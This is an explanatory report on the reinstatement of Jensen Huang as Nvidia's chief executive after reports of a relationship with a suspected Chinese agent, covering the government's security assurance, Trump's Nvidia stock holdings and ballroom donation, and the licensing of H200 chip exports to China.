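Huang's messages may not fill the gaps. He told the House that he dealt mainly with Trump and Howard Lutnick and did not remember whether he had deleted any of his texts with them (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang reveals details of Trump relationship in closed-door testimony*). NPR reported that he routinely deleted messages. Investigators may have to get copies from the officials, whose records Warren and Coons asked the government on 11 November to preserve.

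The officials' input may also have changed few minds. Stanciuc's report of 23 November cites Semafor's finding that a faction of directors had kept pushing for Huang's return after the board ruled it out. The directors who opposed him had meanwhile lost a leading candidate to replace him when Rene Haas, the chief executive of the chip designer Arm, signed a new contract there. An assurance from the government may therefore have mattered mainly because it removed the board's last respectable reason to refuse to reinstate Huang.

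### Where the finding of "no risk" came from

Over the weekend of 21 and 22 November, Attorney General Todd Blanche told Trump and Vance that he had no evidence that Huang posed a risk to national security, according to AsiaOne's sources. Trump and Vance then passed this assurance on to the board.

Although Trump said "we know a lot," three people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the Justice Department did not formally investigate Jensen Huang before Trump pushed for his return. Two others said there was no counterintelligence investigation of him either. US spy agencies had collected information about Alice Huang, but those sources said nothing in it justified a separate inquiry into Jensen Huang.

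Blanche relied instead on two investigations of Nvidia's customers, one into Megaspeed and the other into Super Micro Computer, an American company that builds servers with Nvidia's chips. Investigators suspect both companies of smuggling advanced chips to China. Two of the sources said these inquiries had found no evidence that Huang was acting as an agent of China or had knowingly passed it sensitive chip technology or information. Nvidia was not a target and had cooperated by providing documents, interviews and data.

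This is evidence in Huang's favour. If he had knowingly helped Megaspeed move chips into China, investigators reviewing Nvidia's records of its dealings with Megaspeed would have had a reasonable chance of noticing. But investigators looking into whether a customer smuggled chips do not normally ask what the supplier's chief executive told a companion in private, or whether anyone copied his phone. Nvidia also had some control over what the investigators saw, because they obtained the material through its cooperation rather than a search.

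The sources added that Blanche's determination could change as the two investigations continue. Neither Trump's statement that day nor the board's included that warning.

Blanche has not given details himself. After Huang resigned, Blanche said that the FBI was "looking into" reports of an affair with a spy and had reached no conclusions. At a press conference on 24 November, he repeatedly declined to explain how the administration had decided that Huang was not a threat, though he said he had no reason to call Nvidia "anything other than a good corporate citizen". He also did not say whether federal investigators had interviewed Huang or examined the relationship, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang still has security clearance, sources say* (2026). If they had done neither, it is hard to see how the FBI could have gone from having no conclusions to clearing Huang in under two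 weeks.

Vance gave more detail on 25 November. He told reporters in Ohio that Justice Department and national security officials had informed him that Huang "was under no investigation", and that he had seen no evidence of a crime. The lack of an investigation is weak reassurance, because it could mean that investigators looked and found nothing or that nobody looked, and the Reuters account is closer to the second. A decision not to investigate after a careful review of the intelligence on Alice Huang would be more reassuring. The sources who said that nothing warranted an inquiry imply that something like this happened, but they did not say who reviewed the material or when.

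The customer investigations began before Trump started hinting at Huang's return, so their evidence does not depend on what he wanted. Blanche had to judge whether that evidence was enough to call Huang safe, and he did so after the hints had become public.

### What a criminal inquiry can miss

On 3 December, while Huang was testifying, a Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or Nvidia, as Mollman and Feldman reported. That statement concerns wrongdoing and doesn't answer the security question, although supporters of his return treat statements like it as an answer.

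A prosecutor must prove that a particular person broke a particular law and, for espionage or deliberate export violations, usually that the person knew what they were doing. Counterintelligence officers want to know what a foreign service is trying to obtain and whether it can get it. Federal investigators run the two kinds of inquiry separately. According to AsiaOne, a counterintelligence investigation aims to monitor and neutralise threats rather than build a case for indictment.

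The target of a successful intelligence operation may be innocent. Suppose an agent befriends an executive and copies his phone while he is asleep. The executive has committed no crime and may never learn of the copying, but the agent's employers now have his messages, his contacts and perhaps a way into his company's network. A prosecutor who investigated him would correctly report no evidence of wrongdoing, even though the harm would be as great as if he were guilty.

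Part of that example is close to Jensen Huang's testimony. Asked whether Alice Huang had ever had unmonitored access to his devices, he said he did not believe so. Pressed on whether he had fallen asleep in a room with her while his devices were there, he said he believed this had happened in Shanghai in 2024, according to NPR. No public evidence shows that she touched them. He denies giving her sensitive information and has said it never crossed his mind that she might be an agent. But his good faith does not establish whether his phone was compromised. Investigators would have to examine the devices, and nobody has said publicly that they did so before the board voted.

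The New York Times's intelligence sources believed that Jensen Huang did not know Alice Huang was gathering information. If they are right, he has a strong defence against any accusation of spying. Their belief is also the main reason for a counterintelligence review, because he could not say what he had revealed if he did not know he was a source.

None of this shows that Jensen Huang is a risk now. He says the relationship is over, and the public knows about it. China denies that Alice Huang was an agent, and if the denial is true, most of the concern disappears. Evidence that Jensen Huang never knowingly helped China rules out the worst possibility or at least makes it less likely. But the government could have said all of that on 23 November without claiming to know that his return was safe.

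Steve Cash, a former CIA officer who leads The Steady State, a group of former national security officials, told Reuters that the apparent lack of a formal investigation was "alarming, if unsurprising". Other experts said that federal officials had bypassed standard counterintelligence procedure. In their second question, the senators asked for the assessments and the agencies behind the assurance. By 6 December, a plausible account of the Justice Department's reasoning had emerged, entirely from anonymous sources, but no intelligence assessment was public.

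### Huang's security clearance

Until November, Huang held a security clearance from the Energy Department, which runs the national laboratories that design nuclear weapons. Two officials told the New York Times that it was a limited form of the department's Q clearance, issued for Nvidia's work with Los Alamos National Laboratory. It dated from 2019, according to Inquisitr's *Wright says Jensen Huang 'quite unlikely' to get clearance back* (2026), and the department appears to have extended it in the past two years, so it partly overlapped with the affair.

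News organisations disagreed about when Huang lost his security clearance. On 25 November, CBS News cited sources who said he still had one. Nine days later, CBS News' *Jensen Huang said he wasn't sure if he still has security clearance* (2026) cited three sources who said that it had ended when he resigned and that nobody had restored it. Energy Department officials told the Times that the department revoked it in the days after he left. The later account is more reliable because Energy Secretary Chris Wright confirmed it on the record on 4 December. The earlier sources may not have known that he had lost his clearance.

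Huang's clearance ended with his job, so its loss is not evidence against him. Wright told NBC News that the clearance was for "Jensen as the leader of Nvidia" rather than for him as a person. It covered only what he needed to know to design computing systems for the department, and gave him no general access to the laboratories' secrets.

Wright's view of what should happen next is harder to reconcile with the president's. Wright, a member of Trump's cabinet, said publicly that Huang was "quite unlikely" to get a new clearance, adding, "I don't think we know all the facts yet". Yet eleven days earlier the board had cited the government as its reason for confidence that there was no risk. The two positions are compatible, because US clearance rules resolve doubts in favour of national security and a company's directors can apply a lower standard. Wright thought it "extremely unlikely" that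 anything sensitive had leaked to China from Nvidia's work with his department, but said he couldn't be sure.

Huang told lawmakers that he had not mentioned his contact with Alice Huang on his clearance form, and that his lawyers had advised him it was "unnecessary" to report it. His clearance had ended by the time of the House interview on 1 December, but he was not sure whether it was still active.

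At a defence conference in California on 5 December, CIA Director John Ratcliffe took a stricter view of disclosure, saying the rules would require his own subordinates to disclose such ties (Sinkewicz, 2026, *CIA director pressed on Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's security clearance, China concerns*).

Ratcliffe was talking about intelligence officers, and Huang was a contractor's chief executive with limited access, so the lawyers' advice is less surprising than Ratcliffe's remark makes it look. Their advice would also be much easier to understand if Huang described Alice Huang as a customer he sometimes met than if he told them he was in an intimate relationship with a Chinese citizen. The public record doesn't show which he told them, or when he asked for their advice. Huang's omission also matters for the assurance. Clearance holders report foreign contacts so that security officers can assess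 them at the time, and because Huang left this one off his form, the Energy Department couldn't use the form to assess it.

### When officials learned about Alice Huang

The senators also wanted to know when Trump and his colleagues first heard of the relationship. The New York Times reported the 2025 briefing about a suspected plot and, according to AsiaOne, also reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio briefed Trump about the affair in May. Both reports may be correct, since officials could have suspected a plot long before they knew about the affair.

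The timing matters because a warning in 2025 might have cut the relationship short, while one after Rubio's briefing in May 2026 would have come too late for that. A later warning could still have led to an examination of his devices or a review of his clearance, but no such step has become public. On 8 October 2026, about five months after the reported briefing, Trump presented Huang with the National Medal of Science.

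There is no comparable date for Vance. It is also unclear whether anyone who suspected Alice Huang told the Energy Department, which was responsible for the clearance. If the clearance was extended early in the past two years, that could have been before officials suspected her.

Ratcliffe also said on 5 December that he had briefed the Gang of Eight on the relationship. This group consists of the party leaders in both chambers and the senior members of the two intelligence committees, and the government shares its most sensitive secrets with them. Jim Geraghty, a columnist for National Review, argued that Ratcliffe would not have briefed them unless the intelligence agencies saw a significant threat (Davis, 2026, *Trump spy chief's truth bomb reveals 'de facto' scandal is too big to forget*). Geraghty also thought it made no difference whether Alice Huang was formally a spy if she was reporting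 back to the Chinese government.

His inference is reasonable if the briefing took place before the newspapers had the story. After that, congressional leaders were demanding a briefing, so Ratcliffe would have had reason to give one whatever the agencies thought. Davis's account doesn't say when the briefing happened. Even an early briefing would show only that the CIA took the relationship seriously, not what it thought of Huang's return months later.

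The Gang of Eight includes Chuck Schumer, Hakeem Jeffries, Tom Cotton, Rick Crawford and Jim Himes, all of whom commented on the reinstatement. If Ratcliffe had briefed them before they commented, they had classified information that most of their colleagues lacked. That would give more weight to Cotton's warning about the "tip of the iceberg" and to Himes's restraint.

### Did the FBI warn Huang?

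John Cornyn had asked whether the FBI gave Huang a defensive briefing. On 1 December, Huang testified, "No one in the U.S. government gave me a defensive briefing," according to the transcript quoted by Inquisitr. NPR reported that he also denied receiving any counterintelligence briefing about his relationship with Alice Huang.

A law enforcement source had told Reuters that the FBI gave Nvidia's leadership at least two "defensive briefings" on Chinese espionage tactics. The two accounts conflict only if Huang attended. The FBI could have briefed other executives, or Huang could have heard a general talk on how Chinese intelligence works and not counted it as a warning to him. A general talk would not be the personal warning that Cornyn asked about. The FBI did not respond to Reuters' request for comment. A list of attendees would clear up most of the confusion.

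If Jensen Huang's testimony is accurate, the most important question is Cornyn's follow-up about why nobody warned him. There can be good reasons not to give a warning. The allegation against Alice Huang rests partly on electronic surveillance, and a warning might have alerted her to it. Investigators looking into Megaspeed may also not have wanted to tip off the head of its supplier. But officials have offered neither explanation, and both would mean that the government let a suspected operation against Jensen Huang continue to learn more about it.

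Nvidia said in October that it trusted the government to tell it about anyone the government considered a threat. Based on Huang's evidence, that trust was mistaken.

### Export controls and safeguards

The administration has said publicly that it has found nothing wrong with Nvidia's compliance with export controls. Blanche said so on 24 November, and the Justice Department official repeated it on 3 December. This answer is more direct than most the senators received, though it too depends on investigations that are still open.

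On 4 December, Nvidia told the Securities and Exchange Commission that it could not file its quarterly report on time because of issues connected with Huang and the affair. It said that its own investigation also covers whether anyone broke export-control rules, and that it had found "material weaknesses" in its internal control over financial reporting, according to NPR and Inquisitr. A material weakness is a flaw serious enough that a significant error in the accounts could go unnoticed, and it has no direct bearing on espionage. But the filing means that Nvidia's lawyers were still checking whether the company had obeyed the law under Huang eleven days after the board declared his return safe.

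The senators' last question, about safeguards, has received the least detailed answer. Huang told the Senate that Nvidia had created new posts to oversee compliance and national security and had developed Fleet Intelligence, a technology that helps identify its chips and verify their location. He conceded that some customers and countries might not accept Fleet Intelligence. Matthew Middleton, a White House spokesman, said the administration would keep acting to protect American technology and that the most advanced chips must not go to "Chinese shell companies".

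These measures are meant to track chips, and they don't address the possibility that a foreign intelligence service may have targeted Huang. Useful precautions against that would include inspecting his devices, limiting what he carries to China and requiring him to report foreign contacts. Neither Nvidia nor the administration has said whether it asked him to accept any of these precautions as a condition of his return.

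## Why did President Trump back Huang, and did he stand to gain?

Trump had been speaking up for Huang for days before Todd Blanche gave his assurance, so the assurance can't have been Trump's original reason for backing him. In public, Trump talked about Huang's talent and the good of the country. Democrats suspected a financial motive, because Trump owns Nvidia shares and Nvidia had given $25 million towards his White House ballroom.

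### Trump's case for Huang

On 9 November, three days before Nvidia announced Huang's resignation, Trump said he was "amazed" by the allegations and called him "a very high quality person" (Mollman, *Trump Discloses Hundreds of Stock Trades, Including Nvidia, SpaceX*). A week later a reporter asked whether Nvidia should take Huang back. "I would not mind that," Trump replied. "I think he learned a big lesson."

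Trump became more insistent as the week went on. On 20 November he said that Huang should "make a big apology and go back", and that Chinese President Xi Jinping had described Huang to him as a brilliant man, Mollman reported. Xi's praise was an odd argument for reinstatement, since critics already thought Huang's views on chip sales suited Beijing too well. On 22 November Trump publicly told the directors that reinstating Huang would be best for both Nvidia and the United States.

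The next day Trump declared Huang "exonerated", although neither Nvidia's lawyers nor federal investigators had finished their work. He also believed Huang had done nothing wrong, according to PBS News' *Why Trump pushed for Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia* (2026), whose correspondent spoke to him shortly before the announcement. That is hard to reconcile with the apology and the lesson unless Trump saw the affair as a private failing with no bearing on security, as he probably did.

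Trump's main argument was about talent. In remarks covered by Raw Story's *'Big takeaways'* (2026), he suggested that keeping Huang's "brainpower" in the United States mattered more than any contact Huang had had with China. Steven Cheung of the White House said more bluntly, "We have to protect our geniuses."

This argument is serious. If Nvidia faltered without Huang, the United States might lose more of its lead in AI than a Chinese agent could have taken from him. But that would justify the board's decision only if Nvidia needed him as chief executive. The directors might have kept most of the benefit of his expertise, with less risk, by making him a technical adviser with no say over customers or exports.

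*Nvidia's one-man board* (Basu, 2026) offered more personal explanations. Trump has distrusted the intelligence agencies since the investigation into his 2016 campaign's links to Russia, and Huang's allies appealed to this distrust by presenting Huang as a victim of anonymous leaks and the "deep state". Trump also seems to have seen Huang as a fellow survivor. He posted a doctored version of the famous photograph of himself after the 2024 assassination attempt, with Huang in his place. One source told Axios that Trump had pushed harder for the reinstatement than Huang had.

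### Investors and the share price

Some large shareholders had wanted the board to keep Huang's return possible. When he returned, prominent figures in the technology industry applauded, according to CBS News' *Trump and tech leaders cheer Jensen Huang's Nvidia return*.

Nvidia's shares rose 31.5 per cent on 23 November, adding about $950 billion to the company's value, according to Guardian figures in The News International's *Trump faces scrutiny for making millions from Nvidia stock* (2026). ABC News' *Trump owned at least $12 million in Nvidia stock* (2026) also reported a rise of more than 30 per cent by the close, and Basu reported a rise of nearly 31 per cent. The Nasdaq, a stock index with many technology companies, gained more than 6.5 per cent that day.

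Most of this gain recovered losses caused by Huang's departure. A rise of 31.5 per cent undoes a fall of about 24 per cent, and ABC News found that the shares had regained nearly all they had lost since 12 November. Nvidia had not recovered the larger losses from before he left. The $950 billion figure implies that it ended the day worth a little under $4 trillion, compared with $5.8 trillion in early October.

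The rally is good evidence that investors wanted Huang back, but weaker evidence that Nvidia can't do without him, because part of the rise may have reflected the president's favour. Traders could reasonably expect the government to treat Nvidia better after Trump had personally rescued its chief executive. They also knew no more than the rest of the public about what Chinese intelligence might have learned.

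The administration was divided over whether Nvidia needed Huang. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was also in a dispute with Howard Lutnick over Megaspeed, advised that the company should hire a chief executive from outside. Bessent's department oversees the financial system, so he had as much reason as anyone in government to worry about a market panic. His advice suggests that an official could take that worry seriously and still not want Huang back, although searching for an outsider would have done little to stop the shares from falling that week.

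### What Trump's financial disclosures show

Trump's Nvidia holding grew from between $615,000 and $1.3 million at the end of 2024, just before he returned to office, to between $12.5 million and $58 million a year later, according to CNBC's analysis of his filings, summarised in *Trump’s accounts made 103 Nvidia trades worth up to $97.5M* (Stanciuc, 2026). The share price rose far too little in 2025 to explain this, so most of the increase must have come from purchases. The Washington Post estimated the stake at $13 million to $62 million at the end of August 2026, according to The Dispute Index's *Trump Nvidia stock* (2026). The estimates are wide because the filings give a range of values for each holding, not a number of shares.

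The latest disclosure, released on 19 November, covers September. Mollman found that Trump's accounts bought up to $380,000 of Nvidia shares that month and sold up to $15,000. No public filing shows what he owned on 23 November, but he very probably still had most of the stake. CBS News' *Trump owned millions in Nvidia stock* says he holds "tens of millions" of dollars' worth, which is a little too confident because the true figure could be nearer $10 million.

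The News International put Trump's gain from the day's rise at up to $15 million. At the bottom of the published ranges, it would be about $3 million. Like other shareholders, he was mostly recovering what he had lost since Huang resigned, and ABC News noted that Nvidia makes up a small part of his portfolio. Still, by Monday evening he was millions of dollars better off than if the directors had ignored him and the share price had not moved.

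White House spokesman Davis Ingle said that outside institutions manage Trump's portfolio with computer models that copy stock indexes such as the Schwab 1000, and that neither Trump nor his family can influence what they buy or when. Trump told CBS's *60 Minutes* in November, "I have no idea what the hell they're buying."

The index explanation is plausible, because Nvidia is so large that anyone copying a broad American index has to own a lot of it. Eric Trump's version is less accurate. In May, after Elizabeth Warren accused his father of buying Nvidia stock while helping the company in China, he wrote that the family's assets were in a "blind trust", according to Free Malaysia Today's *Democrats accuse Trump of stock trade corruption* (2026). The owner of a blind trust does not know what is in it, but Trump has put much of his wealth in a revocable trust, which he can change or cancel,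 with his son Donald Trump Jr. as sole trustee. Trump also certified a filing in May that listed a purchase of Nvidia shares worth at least $1 million, according to JBizNews' *Trump’s Q1 Stock Disclosure Shows Big Nvidia, Boeing Bets*. Even if he never chose a share, he could easily have known that he owned Nvidia.

### Did the trades follow inside knowledge?

CNBC compared Trump's trades with government decisions and found several trades close in time to a decision. His accounts bought $5 million to $25 million of Nvidia shares a week after he confirmed a deal on its sales to China in August 2025. They bought more on 6 January 2026, a week before the Commerce Department formally approved sales of Nvidia's advanced H200 chip to China, as NOTUS (2026) pointed out. They sold between $500,001 and $1 million of shares on 18 May, five days after Marco Rubio reportedly briefed Trump about the affair.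 The White House disputes that report, and Trump denies the briefing took place.

These coincidences are weak evidence that the trades relied on advance knowledge. CNBC counted at least 103 Nvidia trades between January 2025 and August 2026, more than one a week, so almost any decision about Nvidia would have fallen close to a trade. The August purchase came after the deal was public, and the January purchase came after Trump announced the H200 decision on 8 December. His accounts sold Nvidia shares four days before that announcement, the opposite of what someone with advance knowledge would do. The May sale was small compared with a stake of at least $12 million, and the accounts bought smaller amounts in the days around it.

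CNBC found no evidence that Trump directed the trades or that his advisers had seen classified intelligence, according to The Dispute Index. In August, Warren and Robert Garcia had asked Trump to name the managers who make the trading decisions, which would be a sensible first question for an inquiry.

Ruben Gallego wanted to know who had traded just before the reinstatement. Trump's filings should soon show part of the answer for his own accounts. By law, he must report a trade within 45 days at most, so he has until about 7 January to report anything his accounts bought or sold on 23 November. He has missed such deadlines before. The cover of the filing he certified in May has a handwritten note that he had paid late fees.

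### Which conflict rules bind a president?

The main federal conflict-of-interest law makes it a crime for executive-branch officials to take part in government matters that affect their own finances, but it exempts the president and vice-president. An assistant secretary who owned $13 million of Nvidia shares and gave the board the same assurance Trump did might well have faced prosecution.

The Office of Government Ethics, which oversees these rules, has long advised presidents to act as if the law applied to them, but nobody can enforce the advice. Earlier presidents often sold their shares or put them in blind trusts, partly to avoid this kind of argument.

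Other laws do apply to Trump. He has to disclose his holdings and trades, and the STOCK Act of 2012 confirms that the ban on insider trading covers presidents. Bribery is also a crime for a president, and the Constitution names it as a ground for impeachment. A prosecutor would have to show that somebody gave Trump something of value in return for an official act. The Supreme Court made any such case harder in 2024, when it gave presidents broad immunity for official conduct.

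Richard Painter, chief White House ethics lawyer under George W. Bush, told Newsweek that outside managers may ease the worry about inside information but do "nothing to address potential conflicts of interest". Painter is right, because Trump could profit from Huang's return without placing a trade if he owned Nvidia shares and persuaded the board to reinstate Huang. Trump has acknowledged persuading the board.

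### The ballroom donation

In October 2026 the Washington Post obtained a confidential list of donors to the ballroom Trump is building at the White House. It showed $25 million each from Nvidia and Apple, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Nvidia and Apple each gave $25M to Trump’s ballroom, Washington Post says*. Huang had already said publicly that Nvidia was contributing, but not how much.

According to The Asian Age's *US Lawmaker* (2026), Representative Gregory Meeks said after Huang's closed House interview on 1 December that the administration had sought the money. Novaknown's *Nvidia Paid $25M for Trump's Ballroom* (2026) reports Huang's sworn testimony that someone from the White House made the request in October 2025, while Trump was deciding whether Nvidia could sell better chips to China. Nvidia paid and asked to remain anonymous. Trump announced his decision on the H200 about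 two months later.

According to The Intellectualist (2026), in *Nvidia Sought Secrecy for $25 Million Trump Ballroom Donation, Records Show*, NBC News reported that Meredith O'Rourke, Trump's longtime political fundraiser, solicited the donation. NBC relied on one anonymous source. Huang may have thought O'Rourke spoke for the White House, or more than one person may have asked. Investigators should find out which, because federal ethics rules limit what officials may request from companies with business before them but do not bind private fundraisers in the same way.

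Nobody has produced evidence that the donation was part of a bargain, and Huang denies that it helped him. It probably didn't hurt him, though, and a company waiting for the president's decision would have found it hard to refuse. According to Novaknown, Trump opened the later negotiations by demanding half of Nvidia's revenue from the China sales, which would be an unlikely demand if the donation had just bought a favour. The donation is an even weaker explanation for the reinstatement, which came more than a year later. The money also went toward a building that Trump wants, not to him personally.

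### An interest is not a motive

Garcia's complaint about presidents meddling in companies they have invested in is the easiest to support, because the filings and Trump's own boasts are enough. No public document or witness has confirmed Chuck Schumer's charge that Trump acted out of self-interest, and no one has produced evidence for Gallego's guess about a ballroom donation.

Trump had both a public and a private reason to want Nvidia's share price to rise. He treats the stock market as a measure of his success, as Basu noted, so a rise would have pleased him even if he had owned no Nvidia stock. His behaviour towards Nvidia alone can't show which reason he acted on.

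Trump's treatment of Intel, another American chipmaker, helps a little to explain his support for Huang. In August 2025, after Senator Tom Cotton questioned the Chinese investments of Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, Trump called Tan "highly conflicted" and demanded his immediate resignation. Tan visited the White House a few days later, and Trump began to praise him. By the end of the month, Intel had agreed to give the government a stake of about 10 per cent, and Tan kept his job.

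Trump at first took opposite positions on the two men, though both faced questions about China, so he does not seem to have applied a consistent rule about security. But the Intel affair shows that he will interfere in a chipmaker's choice of leader when the most obvious financial gain goes to the government. Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado Boulder, saw the Nvidia intervention as "part of the same playbook", according to The Business Times' *Nvidia's board was no match for Trump or Jensen Huang's backers* (2026). If Lipton is right, Trump might have made the same call to Nvidia's directors even if he had owned no Nvidia shares.

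## Which Nvidia chip sales to China had the government approved?

Don Bacon wanted to know who had approved the sale of high-end chips to China. Trump made the main decision himself. On 8 December 2025, he announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to "approved customers" there, according to *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, a briefing by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. The Commerce Department then had to decide which customers to approve.

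BIS, led by Under Secretary of Commerce Jeffrey Kessler, was responsible for that work. It had been reviewing applications to sell such chips to China under a presumption of denial, meaning it normally refused them. On 15 January 2026 it began judging each application on its merits, under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Kessler had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people with knowledge of the matter cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. If they are right, Bacon should direct his question at Trump, Howard Lutnick and Kessler rather than at the civil servants who processed the applications.

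It is less clear whether anyone in the government objected. Four days after Trump's announcement, Elizabeth Warren and six other Democratic senators wrote to Lutnick to ask what position the Justice Department and other agencies had taken (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). An answer would show whether the president had overruled his own security officials.

### How an H200 travels from Taiwan to China

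Factories in Taiwan make the H200, so the shortest route to a Chinese buyer would be across the Taiwan Strait. But BIS still presumes that it will refuse a shipment sent to China from abroad. Nvidia therefore has to take the chips across the Pacific and back:

1. Nvidia brings the chips into the United States, where customs officers collect a tariff of 25 per cent of their value. Trump imposed this tariff on 14 January under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security.
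2. An independent American laboratory tests a sample from each shipment to check that the chips are no more powerful than Nvidia told BIS they were.
3. BIS grants an export licence if it is satisfied with the buyer and with Nvidia's assurances. It can do this before the chips arrive.
4. Nvidia sends the chips on to the buyer in China.

Suppose a Chinese internet company agrees to pay $20 million for 1,000 H200s, and customs officers accept that price as the chips' value. Nvidia owes a $5 million tariff when the chips land, which leaves it with $15 million before its own costs. Raising the price would also raise the tariff, so Nvidia would have to charge about $26.7 million to keep $20 million.

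Trump's proclamation, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (White House, 2026), exempts chips for American data centres, start-ups, research, repairs and public bodies from its 25% tariff. The tariff therefore applies to chips "not intended for use in the United States", in the words of White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*.

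Importers who re-export goods can normally reclaim most of the duty they paid. Livingston International's *U.S. imposes 25% tariff on certain semiconductors* notes that the proclamation allows no such refund. If it did, the government would have to refund most of what it collected, because every chip on this route is re-exported.

The laboratory in the United States examines only the chips, though people often call this stop a security review. BIS depends heavily on Nvidia for information about the customer. Nvidia must confirm that the chips are not for a military user, list any customers in China who will use them over the internet, and show that the sale won't delay American orders. BIS says it will routinely check these assurances.

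The government also capped the amount China may receive at half the H200 computing power that Nvidia has sold to American customers since the chip came out. If Americans had bought two million H200s, for example, China could receive up to one million.

### How many chips BIS licensed

Kessler gave Congress a confidential list of the licence applications. On 19 November, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the export-control law to publish licensing records, which appear in the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Companies had asked to send 3.4 million AI chips to China. BIS approved 879,868 of them, about a quarter, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

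The US approved the sale of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China from December 2025 through May 2026, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). These included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, two of China's largest internet companies, as well as 43,000 for the search company Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. BIS may have approved more since. In July, Reuters named a unit of the telecoms manufacturer ZTE among the latest companies to get permission.

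The records support Senators Warren and Jim Banks, who said earlier in November that the government had reportedly approved sales of hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips. The total includes chips from AMD, a smaller American rival, but the senators' figure would be wrong only if AMD accounted for more than three-quarters of the total.

### How many had reached China

On 22 April 2026 Lutnick told a Senate subcommittee that no H200s had gone to China. He said that his department had licensed the sales but that the Chinese government had not allowed them.

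Chris Coons, who had asked the question, was not satisfied. On 17 March, Huang had told reporters that Nvidia had the approvals it needed from both governments and was restarting production for China. In a letter he released on 5 May, Coons told Lutnick that Huang's account appeared to conflict with Lutnick's, according to his office's *Senator Coons investigates Commerce Secretary Lutnick’s statements on Nvidia H200 chip exports* (2026). He gave Lutnick a week to say how many H200s the department had licensed, how many more it planned to license and how many had been shipped.

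Lutnick's answer about deliveries was probably true. Huang had spoken only of approvals and production, and Reuters reported in May that about ten Chinese companies had permission to buy the H200 but none had received any. The two men disagreed about whether Beijing had agreed to the sales, though Huang may have had approval for some buyers while Beijing was still blocking others. Lutnick's answer could still leave a listener thinking that little was happening, when BIS was approving almost 880,000 chips.

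Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 14 July that H200 shipments had started but that the number was "very few", according to *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (AsiaOne, 2026). *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026), which covers both mainland China and Hong Kong, reports that he also called the quantity "trivial".

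In August, Tencent and ByteDance, which created TikTok, received some Nvidia H200 chips after Beijing began to grant import licences case by case. Each company was understood to have American permission for up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside mainland China (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). In practice that meant Hong Kong, which doesn't have the electricity to run them (Tom's Hardware, *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*).

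The records that Mast published don't show how many chips have arrived since. Their entries are labeled "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Nvidia was not counting on much business from the approved sales. Its November forecast of $130 billion in revenue for the next quarter excluded China, according to *Nvidia sales more than double to $115.8bn as Kress guides to $130bn* (Wraight, 2026).

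Critics are right that the administration approved a very large number of chips, but Chinese data centres were not running 880,000 H200s. Through the summer, the Chinese government did more than the American government to keep the chips out.

### Why the administration allowed the sales

Kessler's brief public explanation, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), was that selling the H200 "under controlled conditions will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Supporters of such sales usually mean by this that Chinese companies that build their AI on American chips will keep needing them, and that the profits will pay for better ones. They argue that if the United States refuses to sell, Chinese chipmakers will get those customers instead.

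The administration also still bars Nvidia from exporting its best chips, the newer Blackwell generation, directly to China. The H200 belongs to an older generation, so in theory the United States can earn money from selling it and still stay ahead.

This plan works only if China buys the chips. Even before BIS changed its rule, David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, said China was "rejecting" the H200 (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). By August, James was reporting that Chinese-made chips had taken over the market there. Beijing seems to have understood that buying American chips would make its companies dependent on them, and to have decided to let in only a few. That weakens the administration's case, though it also means the policy had done less harm by then than its opponents feared.

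### The case against selling

Warren and her colleagues argued in December 2025 that China wants H200s for military and cyber operations as well as for business. Trump's Justice Department had described these chips as "integral to modern military applications" on the day he announced the sales. The senators also pointed out that the head of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, had called the ban on chip shipments his biggest problem.

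They also worried that China would get chips that American universities and start-ups needed. BIS partly addressed this concern in January by requiring exporters to put American orders first.

The buyers are harder to defend, because Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD are all on the Pentagon's 2026 list of companies with alleged links to the Chinese military. But Inquisitr, citing Bloomberg Law, reports that the Pentagon added some approved buyers only after BIS had cleared them. The Pentagon's list is also separate from the Entity List and doesn't automatically bar a company from getting an export licence. BIS could therefore approve Tencent without breaking its own rule if it believed the chips would not go to the armed forces. Coons doubts that anyone can rely on such a belief, because the Communist Party and the army have so much control over private companies in China.

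BIS also cleared New Matrix, a Beijing company, to assemble H200s into AI computers. The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026) reports that when New York Times reporters checked the address the company had given, they found an empty shell with wires hanging from the ceiling. The industrial park's managers had no record of the company. Its owners have ties to an investment fund that the United States blacklisted in 2024, and two analysts thought New Matrix might be a front for companies connected with that fund.

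New Matrix could have premises elsewhere, and the analysts could be wrong. Still, a call to the property manager would have given BIS a reason to ask more questions before it approved the company.

### Is the tariff a tax on exports?

Ron Wyden and Richard Neal, the senior Democrats on the Senate and House committees that handle taxes and tariffs, cited cases like this in accusing Lutnick's department of "a profound lack of due diligence". They wrote to him on 12 November to open an investigation and ask him to preserve records (Senate Finance Committee, 2026). They objected that Trump had allowed the sales after reportedly learning of Huang's relationship with Alice Huang, and after Huang and Nvidia had directed at least $26 million towards projects Trump favoured.

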